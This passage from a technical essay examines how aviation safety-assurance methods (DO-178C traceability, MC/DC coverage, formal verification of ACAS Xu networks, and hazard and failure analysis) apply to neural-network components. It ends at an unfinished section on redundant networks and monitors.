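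The advantage is that the conventional algorithm still exists. Engineers can run it on the ground, where speed hardly matters, and obtain the right answer for any combination of aircraft weight, temperature and wind. If g is the algorithm and h is the network, they can write the intended behaviour in one line:

|h(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in the ODD

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference, for example 1,000 feet. People wrote the algorithm g to meet requirements, so they can trace it to them in the usual way. Only the step from g to the network needs a new method.

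Suppose such a function had five inputs and the engineers wanted to test every combination of 20 values for each. That would take 3.2 million runs. If the algorithm needed one second per run, 100 processors would finish in about nine hours. Wherever the network differed too much from the algorithm, the engineers could test more densely or generate more training examples without labeling anything by hand.

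This comparison serves both purposes of tracing. If the network fails to do something it should, its answer differs from the algorithm's by more than ε. The same is true if it does something extra, because its only output is an altitude and it can misbehave only by giving a wrong one. Engineers still have to consider what happens between the tested points and whether the algorithm itself is right, though ordinary reviews already deal with the second question. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) examines networks that engineers have proposed for compressing the data of collision-avoidance systems. Those networks have a similar reference to compare against.

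### What drops out at Level D

The low assurance level also made the adviser easier to approve. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) goes through the existing standards objective by objective and concludes that a Level D system containing a neural network can meet every applicable objective without new regulations.

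Their conclusion depends on several assumptions. They consider only the trained network, leave the surrounding software to DO-178C as usual, and exclude models that continue to learn in flight. They also place training at the system level, before software development starts, so the software team receives the trained network as a finished design. The written requirements for the network then count as the high-level software requirements, and the network itself counts as the low-level requirements. This idea comes from DO-331, the supplement on model-based development.

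With this arrangement, traceability breaks between the high-level and low-level requirements, and the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D. The table shows the effect on the technical objectives of DO-178C.

| Area | Objectives that apply at Level D | Objectives that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Development | High-level requirements, including derived ones; software architecture; executable program | Low-level requirements, including derived ones; source code |
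| Checks on high-level requirements | Compliance with system requirements and traceability to them; accuracy and consistency | Compatibility with the target computer; verifiability; conformity to writing standards; accuracy of algorithms |
| Checks on design and code | Separation between software of different levels; correctness of parameter data files | All checks on low-level requirements and source code, including traceability |
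| Testing | Compliance and robustness against high-level requirements; compatibility with the target computer | Compliance and robustness against low-level requirements |
| Test coverage | Coverage of high-level requirements | Coverage of low-level requirements; structural coverage |

Only nine of the 43 verification objectives apply at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues would meet most of these with written requirements, reviews and requirements-based tests, including tests with abnormal inputs. Half of the 26 objectives at Level D concern planning, version control, quality assurance and liaison with the authority, which differ little whether or not a program contains a neural network. The hardware standard, DO-254, does not require traceability of low-level requirements at Level D either.

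This is a convincing reading of the standards, but it shows only that an applicant at Level D does not have to trace a neural network, not that anyone can. Two of the objectives in the table require the high-level requirements to comply with the system requirements and to be traceable to them. Both are satisfied automatically because the same requirements serve as the system requirements and the high-level requirements.

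Whether a network can comply with DO-178C also depends on how the applicant classifies its weights. The standard has a category called parameter data items for files of numbers, such as configuration tables, that influence a program's behaviour without changing its code. Weights seem to fit this description, but an applicant who put them in this category would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them, even at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they treat the weights as part of the design.

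In the cruise-altitude project, Collins and the FAA went beyond the ordinary Level D objectives and worked out new kinds of evidence, about the training data and the ODD, that DO-178C does not mention. This suggests that they saw a gap even at Level D and wanted to fill it while the consequences of a mistake were minor.

At Level C, unlike Level D, the low-level requirements must be accurate, consistent and traceable. Dmitriev and colleagues write that the traceability objectives "are not achievable for an ML model". They think that running the model on test data could replace many of the reviews, as simulation does in model-based development, but would not solve the tracing problem. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, also reports compliance at Level D and gaps at the three higher levels for a network that reads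 airport signs.

### A task without a reference algorithm

Gariel and colleagues compare radar and cameras for detecting other aircraft. Engineers understand the physics of a radar signal from transmission to echo, and they use well-known algorithms to process the echo and calculate distance from its travel time. They can therefore justify the radar's design part by part, then as a whole. A camera doesn't measure distance directly, and the light, weather and background vary in more ways than anyone can model, so engineers train a neural network on the images and measure how well the whole system works.

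Engineers can establish the right answer for a particular camera picture by looking at it or from the recorded positions of the two aircraft, but they have no reference algorithm that computes the answer for every possible picture. Each new real test case requires flying time or manual work. A simulator can produce many pictures with known answers, but the team must show that the simulated pictures resemble real ones closely enough.

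*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta et al., 2025) tests a Level D process on a perception task. The system uses YOLOv8, an object-detection network, to pick out military and civilian vehicles for the crews of surveillance aircraft. The network met its overall accuracy targets but did better on some classes of vehicle than on others. Its performance fell when the images were noisy or the surroundings changed. Some of the data lacked details of lighting or weather, which makes it hard to trace a requirement about dusk or rain to the images meant to support it. Later monitoring revealed vehicles and conditions that the data had not represented.

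Sridhar and colleagues combine their findings into a score from 0 to 100, a weighted sum of the scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. A weighted sum can hide gaps that tracing exposes. With equal weights, a project that scored 40 for development because of poor data, and 95 for everything else, would get about 81, which they class as "strong assurance". Under traditional tracing, a single requirement without code is a defect, however good the rest of the project is.

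### When the examples are the only requirement

The intended behaviour of the cruise-altitude adviser exists independently of the training data. Comparison with the conventional algorithm can therefore replace tracing. The safety argument keeps the same statements, with a tolerance added. Premise (A) holds, and the difficulty is with a tool.

Runway detection is a less clear case. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway, but engineers can state the intended result without using training images. They can calculate where the runway's outline should appear in the camera image from its surveyed corners and the aircraft's position and attitude. This calculation is an independent check on both the labels and the network's answers, so premise (A) holds for each case they check. For all other cases, they depend on how well their sample represents the ODD. They can support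 the claim that the network does what they intended, but the claim that it does nothing else is much weaker than it would be for ordinary code.

Machine learning challenges the paradigm when examples are the only statement of what people want, because premise (A) then fails. For example, developers might train a model to advise crews when to abandon an approach in gusty wind, using the recorded decisions of experienced captains who cannot explain their judgement as a rule. If some of those decisions were mistakes, there is no requirement that would reveal them, and a model that reproduces them scores perfectly. A separate test set does not solve this if it comes from the same captains. Better links between weights and data would not solve it either, because the developers have no standard for judging the data. They could show that the model agrees with the captains, but not that the captains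 were right.

The developers might still find a standard outside the recordings, such as a limit on how hard the aircraft may touch down or how far it may drift from the centreline. They would then have a written requirement again and need only a tool to check the model against it.

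## Structural coverage and formal proof

Traceability records can look complete even when a programmer has added a few lines to handle a case that no requirement mentions and forgotten to report them. Structural coverage does not depend on the records, so it can reveal such lines if the requirements-based tests never run them.

A full set of requirements-based tests can miss some of a program's behavior because two engineers may write different code for the same requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a program that monitors a stop light. One engineer writes that red is on when the red lamp is lit, and another writes that red is on when neither green nor yellow is. The two versions agree as long as one lamp is lit, but they differ if the power fails and all three go dark. A tester who has only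 the requirement does not know which version is running.

When code never runs during the tests, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Code with no purpose is an unintended function that could run in flight under conditions nobody has tested. The team has to find out which explanation is right. Testers are not allowed to write a test just by reading the code and finding a way to make it run, because they would then take the expected result from the code itself, and a programming mistake could pass the test.

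### Three measures of coverage

DO-178C uses three main measures of coverage. Statement coverage, which applies from Level C upwards, requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage, added at Level B, also requires every decision to come out both true and false. A condition is a single true-or-false check, such as "height below 800 feet", and a decision is the whole expression that combines one or more conditions. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result of its decision while the others stay the same.

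The central line of the landing-gear warning has three conditions:

`unsafe = descending && (height_ft < 800) && !all_legs_locked;`

The warning is a Level C function, so one test that runs this line is enough, whatever the values. Decision coverage would need two tests, for instance one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. If the programmer had typed "or" in place of both "ands", the result would still be true in the first test and false in the second, so these two tests would miss the mistake.

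At Level A, the testers would need four tests. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* gives the general pattern for conditions joined by "and": one test with all of them true, then one for each condition in which only that condition is false.

| Test | Descending | Below 800 feet | A leg not locked | Result | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
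| 1 | True | True | True | True | The warning condition is met |
| 2 | False | True | True | False | With test 1, the effect of descending |
| 3 | True | False | True | False | With test 1, the effect of height |
| 4 | True | True | False | False | With test 1, the effect of the locks |

The programmer's "or" now fails tests 2, 3 and 4. Three conditions have only eight combinations, so MC/DC saves few tests here, but the saving grows quickly as conditions are added. A decision with n independent conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five pieces of Level A avionics from 1995. More than 16,000 of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 independent conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost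 22 years.

MC/DC has never been popular. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, more than 75% of respondents found the requirement difficult to meet, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many also doubted that it found enough errors to be worth the effort. But Hayhurst and Veerhusen also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, in which the tests added to reach MC/DC found important errors and cost little more than reaching a lower level of coverage.

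### Full coverage from one picture

All of these measures assume that a program's behaviour depends on which statements run and how its decisions come out. In a neural network, the behaviour depends mostly on the weights. The code that evaluates a layer can be as short as this:

```
for each unit j:
    sum = b[j]
    for each input i:
        sum = sum + w[j][i] * x[i]
    if sum > 0: output[j] = sum
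    else:       output[j] = 0
```

The last two lines are the fixed function that the unit applies to its sum, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Because of this loop, one test can cover a whole network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. Even MC/DC, the strictest of the three measures, is easy to achieve. The only decision apart from the loops is "sum > 0", which has one condition, so the tests need only make it true once and false once. In a network with thousands of units, almost any picture will make some sums positive and others negative.

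Structural coverage still has some use for the code around the network. For example, it can show that the tests never reached the lines that handle a missing camera frame. But for the network itself, coverage no longer supports the claim that the program does only what its developers intended. The FAA calls this part of the safety argument innocuity and regards it as the largest challenge for AI.

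### Counting neurons instead of statements

Researchers have tried to build a measure of coverage that suits networks. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, introduced neuron coverage, which treats each unit, or neuron, as something to exercise. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is the share of neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test:

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (total number of neurons)

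*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this with statement coverage. It is also close to what decision coverage would measure if a programmer wrote a separate "if" for every neuron instead of using a loop.

Neuron coverage does distinguish between sets of tests. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%. The figure depends on the network and the activation threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network where the same input yields 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

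Later measures are meant to be harder to satisfy. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) defines several of those in the table. The definition of surprise coverage comes from a review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach |
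| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs above or below the range that occurred on the training data |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Only the outputs above that range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that were among the k most active in their layer in at least one test |
| Surprise coverage | How far the network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data |

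### Do these measures find faults?

Most of the studies that tried to answer this used adversarial examples as the faults to be found. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. The usual way to make one reverses the logic of training. Training changes the weights to reduce the error, while the attacker keeps the weights and changes the input to increase it. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, computes

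x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL contains the slope of the error with respect to each pixel. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction makes the error larger.

Small changes to an image can matter because they add up over many pixels. Suppose a unit reads 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel moves by one shade out of 256 in the unfavourable direction, the unit's sum changes by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Changing a single pixel from black to white would change the sum by only 2.55.

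Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks to also activate as many neurons as possible. They generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, which classified digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. If neuron coverage were a good guide, the sets with higher coverage should have exposed more faults. Only two of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural and to push the networks' answers towards a few classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, though they do not conclude that it is useless.

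*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier, more favourable results. The researchers who reported them had searched for adversarial examples while raising coverage, and that search, rather than the higher coverage, probably exposed the faults. Adversarial examples turned up throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define.

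Yang and colleagues then repeated and extended an earlier study on four sets of images and nine networks. DeepHunter, a program that uses coverage to guide how it alters images, found fewer faults than gradient-based attacks. Yang and colleagues also found no significant difference in quality between networks retrained on altered images that had raised coverage and networks retrained on altered images that had not. However, retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the faults that DeepHunter had found, so the two methods seem to expose different weaknesses. This result is more favourable to coverage-guided testing, but coverage may not be the reason for it, since DeepHunter also rotates and blurs images. Still, the faults remained hard to repair even when they restricted DeepHunter to the kinds of change that gradient methods make.

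Kim and colleagues examined a more recent measure called Neural Coverage (NLC), which its developers designed to meet eight requirements. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger set has lower coverage even though it contains every test in the smaller one.

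As first proposed, NLC updates its figure only when the figure rises, so the order of the tests matters. Starting with 10 and −10 gives a final figure of 100, while starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the result by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. It may still help a program choose varied tests, but an authority could not use it as a threshold for approval.

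These studies concern image classifiers and steering networks outside aviation, and the faults they count are mostly deliberate attacks rather than errors an aircraft would encounter. They are therefore weak evidence about how many operational errors a given test set would miss. Even if neuron coverage and faults were strongly correlated, coverage would have a more basic problem. An engineer can read a line of ordinary code that the tests never ran and decide whether a requirement is missing, but a neuron that the tests never activated offers nothing comparable to read, and no requirement states when it should be active. Activating the neuron also does not show that it did the right thing. Goodloe reaches a similar conclusion in the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, finding that activating all the neurons is not difficult but not very meaningful either.

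Measuring input coverage is more promising. Kim and colleagues describe input domain coverage, a method that extracts the main features in which inputs vary and counts how many combinations of them the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with finding faults. Like a check that the test pictures cover the ODD, it cannot reveal gaps in features that are missing from the list.

### Proof over every input in a range

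Formal verification is the strongest substitute for structural coverage. Engineers state a property and use a program to prove that it holds for every input in a given set, without testing each one, or to find an input that violates it. If the developers can state everything the network must not do, a proof supports the claim about unintended behaviour more directly than coverage does.

For example, a network might have one input x, two ReLU units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and the output y = a − b. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3.

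A quick method tracks only the range of each quantity. Here a lies between 0 and 3, and b between 0 and 2, so y must lie between −2 and 3. That is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation ignores the fact that a and b depend on the same x. The engineers can get an exact answer by considering the two states of the second unit separately:

- If x is below 1, then b = 0 and y = x, which is less than 1.
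- If x is 1 or more, then b = x − 1 and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The property therefore holds for all the infinitely many values of x in the range. Such proofs are difficult because each ReLU can be in either of two states. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, although many cannot occur.

Practical verifiers combine these two ideas. As Goodloe explains, some use abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that is sure to contain it, as the ranges did above. Others turn the question into a system of constraints and use a general solver to search for a solution that breaks the property. If the solver shows that none exists, this proves the property.

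### The collision-avoidance table

The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems became the main test case for these methods. Its predecessor, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers designed the logic of TCAS around particular scenarios, but had a computer calculate the logic of ACAS X.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which led the development, described the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). Engineers write a probabilistic model of how the two aircraft may move in the next moments and assign costs to undesirable events, with a very high cost for a collision and lower ones for alerts and for reversing earlier advice. The computer then works backwards through the possible situations by dynamic programming. The expected cost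 J of a situation s is

J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

where a is an advisory, c its immediate cost, and P the probability that situation s′ comes next. The computer stores the expected cost of each advisory in each situation in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and selects the advisory with the lowest cost.

For example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 100 for an alert. If one in 50 cases without an alert ends in a collision, the expected penalty for staying silent is 200. If an alert reduces the risk to one in 1,000, the expected penalty for alerting is 100 + 10 = 110, so the system alerts. If the risk without an alert is only one in 200, the expected penalty for staying silent is 50, so the system stays silent.

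According to the developers of ACAS X, a computer calculated its advisories from a model and a set of costs that people had written down and could review. Radar recordings helped the developers model how aircraft fly, but the computer did not learn the advisories from examples with correct answers. Their account therefore does not support the FAA's statement that ACAS X uses "weighted risk models developed through machine learning", at least in the sense that matters for approval. A disputed entry in the table may be tedious to explain, but engineers can recalculate it. ACAS X is thus a poor precedent for approving a network trained on images.

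In a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, the table for turn advisories took up more than two gigabytes, too much for typical certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft would lose vertical separation. Each network had 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. It took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It scored five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issued the one with the lowest score.

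### What Reluplex could prove

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver for networks of this kind. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. Reluplex temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one unit at a time, and considers a unit's two states separately only when the repairs keep failing. This avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

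The team wrote ten properties and tested each on the networks to which it applied. The results were mixed:

- When the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advisory. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks concerned, within stated ranges of distance and speed.
- When the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.
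- When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network either repeats it or advises clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network tested did neither.
- When the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn. Reluplex could not settle this for the one network tested.

The third result is a specific behaviour that nobody intended and an input that reproduces it, which is what testers hope to get from structural coverage. Statement coverage of the same network would have been 100% and would not have revealed the behaviour.

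### Safe answers and an unsafe flight

These properties concern one advisory at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and the movements that follow them. A network might advise a left turn, then a right turn once the aircraft's relative positions have changed, then a left turn again. Each advisory could satisfy every property while the turns cancelled out and the aircraft continued towards each other.

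Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They divided the possible positions, headings and speeds into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to check whether an aircraft following the networks' advice from a safe starting point could end up in one. Whenever the method failed to prove safety, they made the cells smaller, until they found examples in which the original networks also led to a collision. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory at once, and the other aircraft flew straight.

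The finding applies to an early prototype and is not evidence that the ACAS Xu tables or any system in service are unsafe. It also does not contradict the Reluplex proofs, which covered only the network. Whether aircraft collide depends on the closed loop formed by the network, the aircraft and the other traffic.

Julian's 2019 work on collision-avoidance networks shows the wider proof can also succeed. He used verifiers to bound the networks' outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. For simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, he proved that the aircraft would stay apart as long as their movements remained within stated limits. When he relaxed the limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. An applicant would therefore have to justify the limits as carefully as the proof.

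For collision avoidance, then, the loss of structural coverage is a problem with a tool, and engineers can use formal proof instead. People can state what the system must prevent, and a proof or a counterexample shows whether the system prevents it. Goodloe gives ACAS Xu as an example of a system with "actionable specifications", requirements precise enough for engineers to derive tests, proofs or in-flight checks from.

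### Images and the limits of proof

Verifiers have improved since Reluplex, but a large network is still hard to analyse over a wide range of inputs. In 2023, Durand and colleagues judged formal verifiers slow, restricted to small networks of simple design and unable to scale to real aerospace models. Some verifiers can attempt more than this suggests. The 2022 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. However, those problems covered only small changes to the pixels of given photographs. A smaller set of inputs makes the proof easier because fewer units can switch between their two states. The ACAS Xu networks were tiny, but some of the properties covered thousands of feet of distance and a wide range of speeds.

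For image classifiers, the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. In Goodloe's formulation, a network N is robust at an image x₀ if small changes do not alter its answer:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀)

Here ‖x − x₀‖ measures the difference between the images, for example as the largest change in any pixel, and δ is the limit on that difference. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, allowing each pixel to change by up to one shade in either direction gives about 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images. A proof covers all of them, which are far too many to test one by one.

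The property is useful against sensor noise, and it rules out adversarial attacks within the limit. As evidence about a runway detector, it has three weaknesses. First, it compares the network's answer with its own answer for the original image, so a network that misses the runway in x₀ can satisfy the property by also missing it in every nearby image. Second, it applies only around the images the engineers chose. Third, a change that a pilot would hardly notice can fall outside the limit. A slightly brighter scene may shift every pixel by 20 shades, and a camera tilt of one degree may change many pixels completely. Durand and colleagues note that methods for such changes exist, but that they either alter the training process or need a full model of how the camera forms its image, which may be impractical.

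Goodloe adds that robustness may conflict with accuracy, citing strong evidence that a classifier cannot have both. If so, training a network until its robustness is easy to prove may cause it to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

A better property would concern the runway itself. Engineers might want to prove this:

for every image x of a runway within the ODD, the network's outline lies within ε of the true outline

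Verifiers can calculate the true outline of a network's possible outputs, but they need a mathematical description of the set of inputs, and nobody can write one for images of a runway. For ACAS Xu, that set was a range of distances, angles and speeds, which fits on one line.

Goodloe thinks so many researchers verify the same few properties because hardly any others are known in a form that a verifier can use. He sees some hope in topological data analysis, which looks for stable geometric features in large data sets. Engineers might turn such features into properties that a network must satisfy, but he describes this as basic research that will probably take some time to reach industrial practice.

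The obstacle is the lack of a description of the images, which a faster verifier would not supply. Structural coverage fails for every neural network, but this is a problem only with the tool. Formal proof can replace it in collision avoidance and other functions that have a few measurable inputs and a written safety property. For most image recognition, engineers can prove only local properties and must rely on statistical testing for the rest, so the difficulty there lies in premise (A), about stating the intended behaviour.

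## Hazard and failure analysis

If engineers can only test an image network statistically, they have to expect it to be wrong sometimes. In the safety assessment, they must then establish what a wrong answer does to the aircraft and how often that will happen. The four methods they normally use for this all rely to some degree on premise (B), that engineers can assign hazards to components whose failures they can list and keep independent.

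### The four methods

A functional hazard assessment starts from a list of what the aircraft or system must do and produces a list of failure conditions with their severities. In the landing-gear example, these conditions include a false warning and a missing warning.

To build a fault tree, engineers start with one failure condition and ask which events could cause it, then what could cause those events, until they reach basic events with known failure rates. An "or" gate joins events that are each sufficient alone, and their probabilities roughly add up. An "and" gate joins events that must happen together, so engineers multiply the probabilities. The finished tree gives the probability of the failure condition and the combinations of events that lead to it. In the landing-gear example, each altimeter gives an undetected wrong height about 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so an "and" gate gives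 a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ that both do so in the same hour.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a list of parts and the ways each can fail. For every failure mode, engineers record the effect on the system and the aircraft, and how someone could detect it. A landing-gear lock switch can stick open, stick closed or flicker. If it sticks closed, it reports a raised leg as locked, and no warning sounds. The FAA's *System Safety Handbook* describes a similar method, fault hazard analysis, which requires realistic failure modes, a measure of their probability and a clear boundary between success and failure.

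Common-cause analysis checks the "and" gates by examining every place where the safety argument relies on two things failing independently. Engineers look for anything that could defeat both, such as a burst tyre that cuts two cables or a design mistake in two identical boxes. They list these shared causes, which they must then remove or include in the calculation. For example, if a fault in a shared power supply could shift both altimeter readings equally and occurs 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the total is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 400 times the figure from the "and" gate.

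In its guidance on system design, the FAA treats any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

### Wrong answers from working equipment

The functional hazard assessment barely changes when a system contains a neural network. An aircraft that taxis onto an active runway is in the same danger whether a network, a conventional program or a pilot misread the sign. The FAA therefore expects engineers to assign a trained model's DAL with the existing method, as a starting point for its safety assurance.

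FMEA is affected most because it covers only failures, and a misread image is not a failure in the usual sense. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. A mistake in the requirements, design or implementation is an error, which may cause a failure but is not one itself. A failure condition can result from either a failure or an error, so the hazard assessment still covers misread images.

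In the earlier example, a camera and a network replaced the lock switches. The camera can stop working, dirt can cover the lens, and a fault in a memory chip can corrupt a weight. Engineers can analyse these problems in the usual way. But the network can also mistake an unlocked leg for a locked one without any component failing, by applying the same formula that gave the right answer for the previous 9,999 pictures.

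Engineers can still list "wrong answer" as a failure mode and work out its effects, because the effects don't depend on the cause. It is harder to identify the cause, estimate the failure rate and find a means of detection. A switch sticks because its contacts wear, and its manufacturer knows how often that happens, but the network may fail because of a combination of light, dirt and viewing angle that nobody has thought of, which is why the FAA warns about anomalous behaviour. The agency's proposed stress testing can find failure modes that engineers would not have predicted, but it cannot show that no others remain.

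### One network, three levels of hazard

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* shows how much the severity of a failure depends on how a network is used. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, trained one network to find airport signs in camera images and considered three products that might use it.

| Use | Role of the pilot | DAL |
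|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud in the cockpit | Sees the signs and controls the aircraft | D |
| Warns of a sign such as "do not enter" and brakes if the crew does not react | Can override the warning and the brakes | C |
| Guides a fully autonomous aircraft along the taxiways | None | B or A, depending on the aircraft category |

The network was a version of YOLOv2, a compact object detector. The researchers used a flight simulator to generate about 1,000 labelled pictures at four airports in varied weather and light, and selected 500. They also took about 50 frames from online videos of taxiing aircraft. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs, and it found more than 99% in the combined simulated and real test pictures.

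Early versions did worse, so the researchers looked for the causes of the detection failures. The most common causes were too few training images of a particular condition and misplaced labels in the simulated data. This is similar to FMEA, except that the engineers discover the failure modes after the network has failed.

Dmitriev and colleagues did not do a formal safety assessment, so the DALs are reasoned estimates. Their test result is the same for all three products, but its significance differs greatly. Missing one sign in 100 is tolerable in a device that reads signs aloud, but an autonomous aircraft would pass 100 signs every few days, and so would miss about one in that time.

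### Ten missed frames in a row

A single missed frame need not matter, because a camera takes many pictures each second. Suppose a runway detector misses the runway in 1% of frames, and the aircraft is in danger only if it misses ten in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability for a given run of ten frames would be

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If a network misses the runway in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻²⁰, far below the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. But the ten frames show the same runway in the same light, perhaps within a single second, so the misses are probably correlated. Suppose that on one approach in 1,000, low sun on wet concrete makes the network miss the runway in every frame. These approaches account for only a tenth of all missed frames, and the average miss rate is still 1%. But the probability of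 ten misses in a row is now about 10⁻³ per approach. A fleet that flies a million approaches a year would have about 1,000 such failures in that time.

The average miss rate per frame does not show whether the misses occur in long runs. Engineers have to count the approaches that contain a long run of misses, and their test data must include approaches with low sun on wet concrete.

### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

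A second network might catch what the first one misses. Aircraft makers have used the same idea with ordinary software. On the Airbus A310, two different programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can use backup procedures to land safely.

Redundant hardware works well because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to design faults in software. Knight and Leveson tested whether software versions fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

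The researchers asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

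The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One of the Irvine programs failed 97 times, and a particular Virginia program failed on 94 of those same inputs, when less than one such overlap would be expected by chance.

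Some of the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They stress that their experiment covers only one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. The result shows that several versions combined may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes they fail independently, but not that using several versions is useless.

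Two networks trained on similar data may have even more in common than two programmers. They learn from the same examples, with the same labels and the same gaps. If A and B are the events that each network fails throughout an approach, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose each network fails on one approach in 1,000. The table shows how the result depends on the share of the first network's failures in which the second also fails.

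| Share of failures in common | Probability that both fail, per approach |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent networks) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 97% (as for the Irvine program above) | About 10⁻³ |

At 97%, the second network adds almost no protection. To justify the figure of 10⁻⁶, an applicant would have to show that the second network works on 999 of every 1,000 approaches where the first fails.

### Two different networks and a monitor

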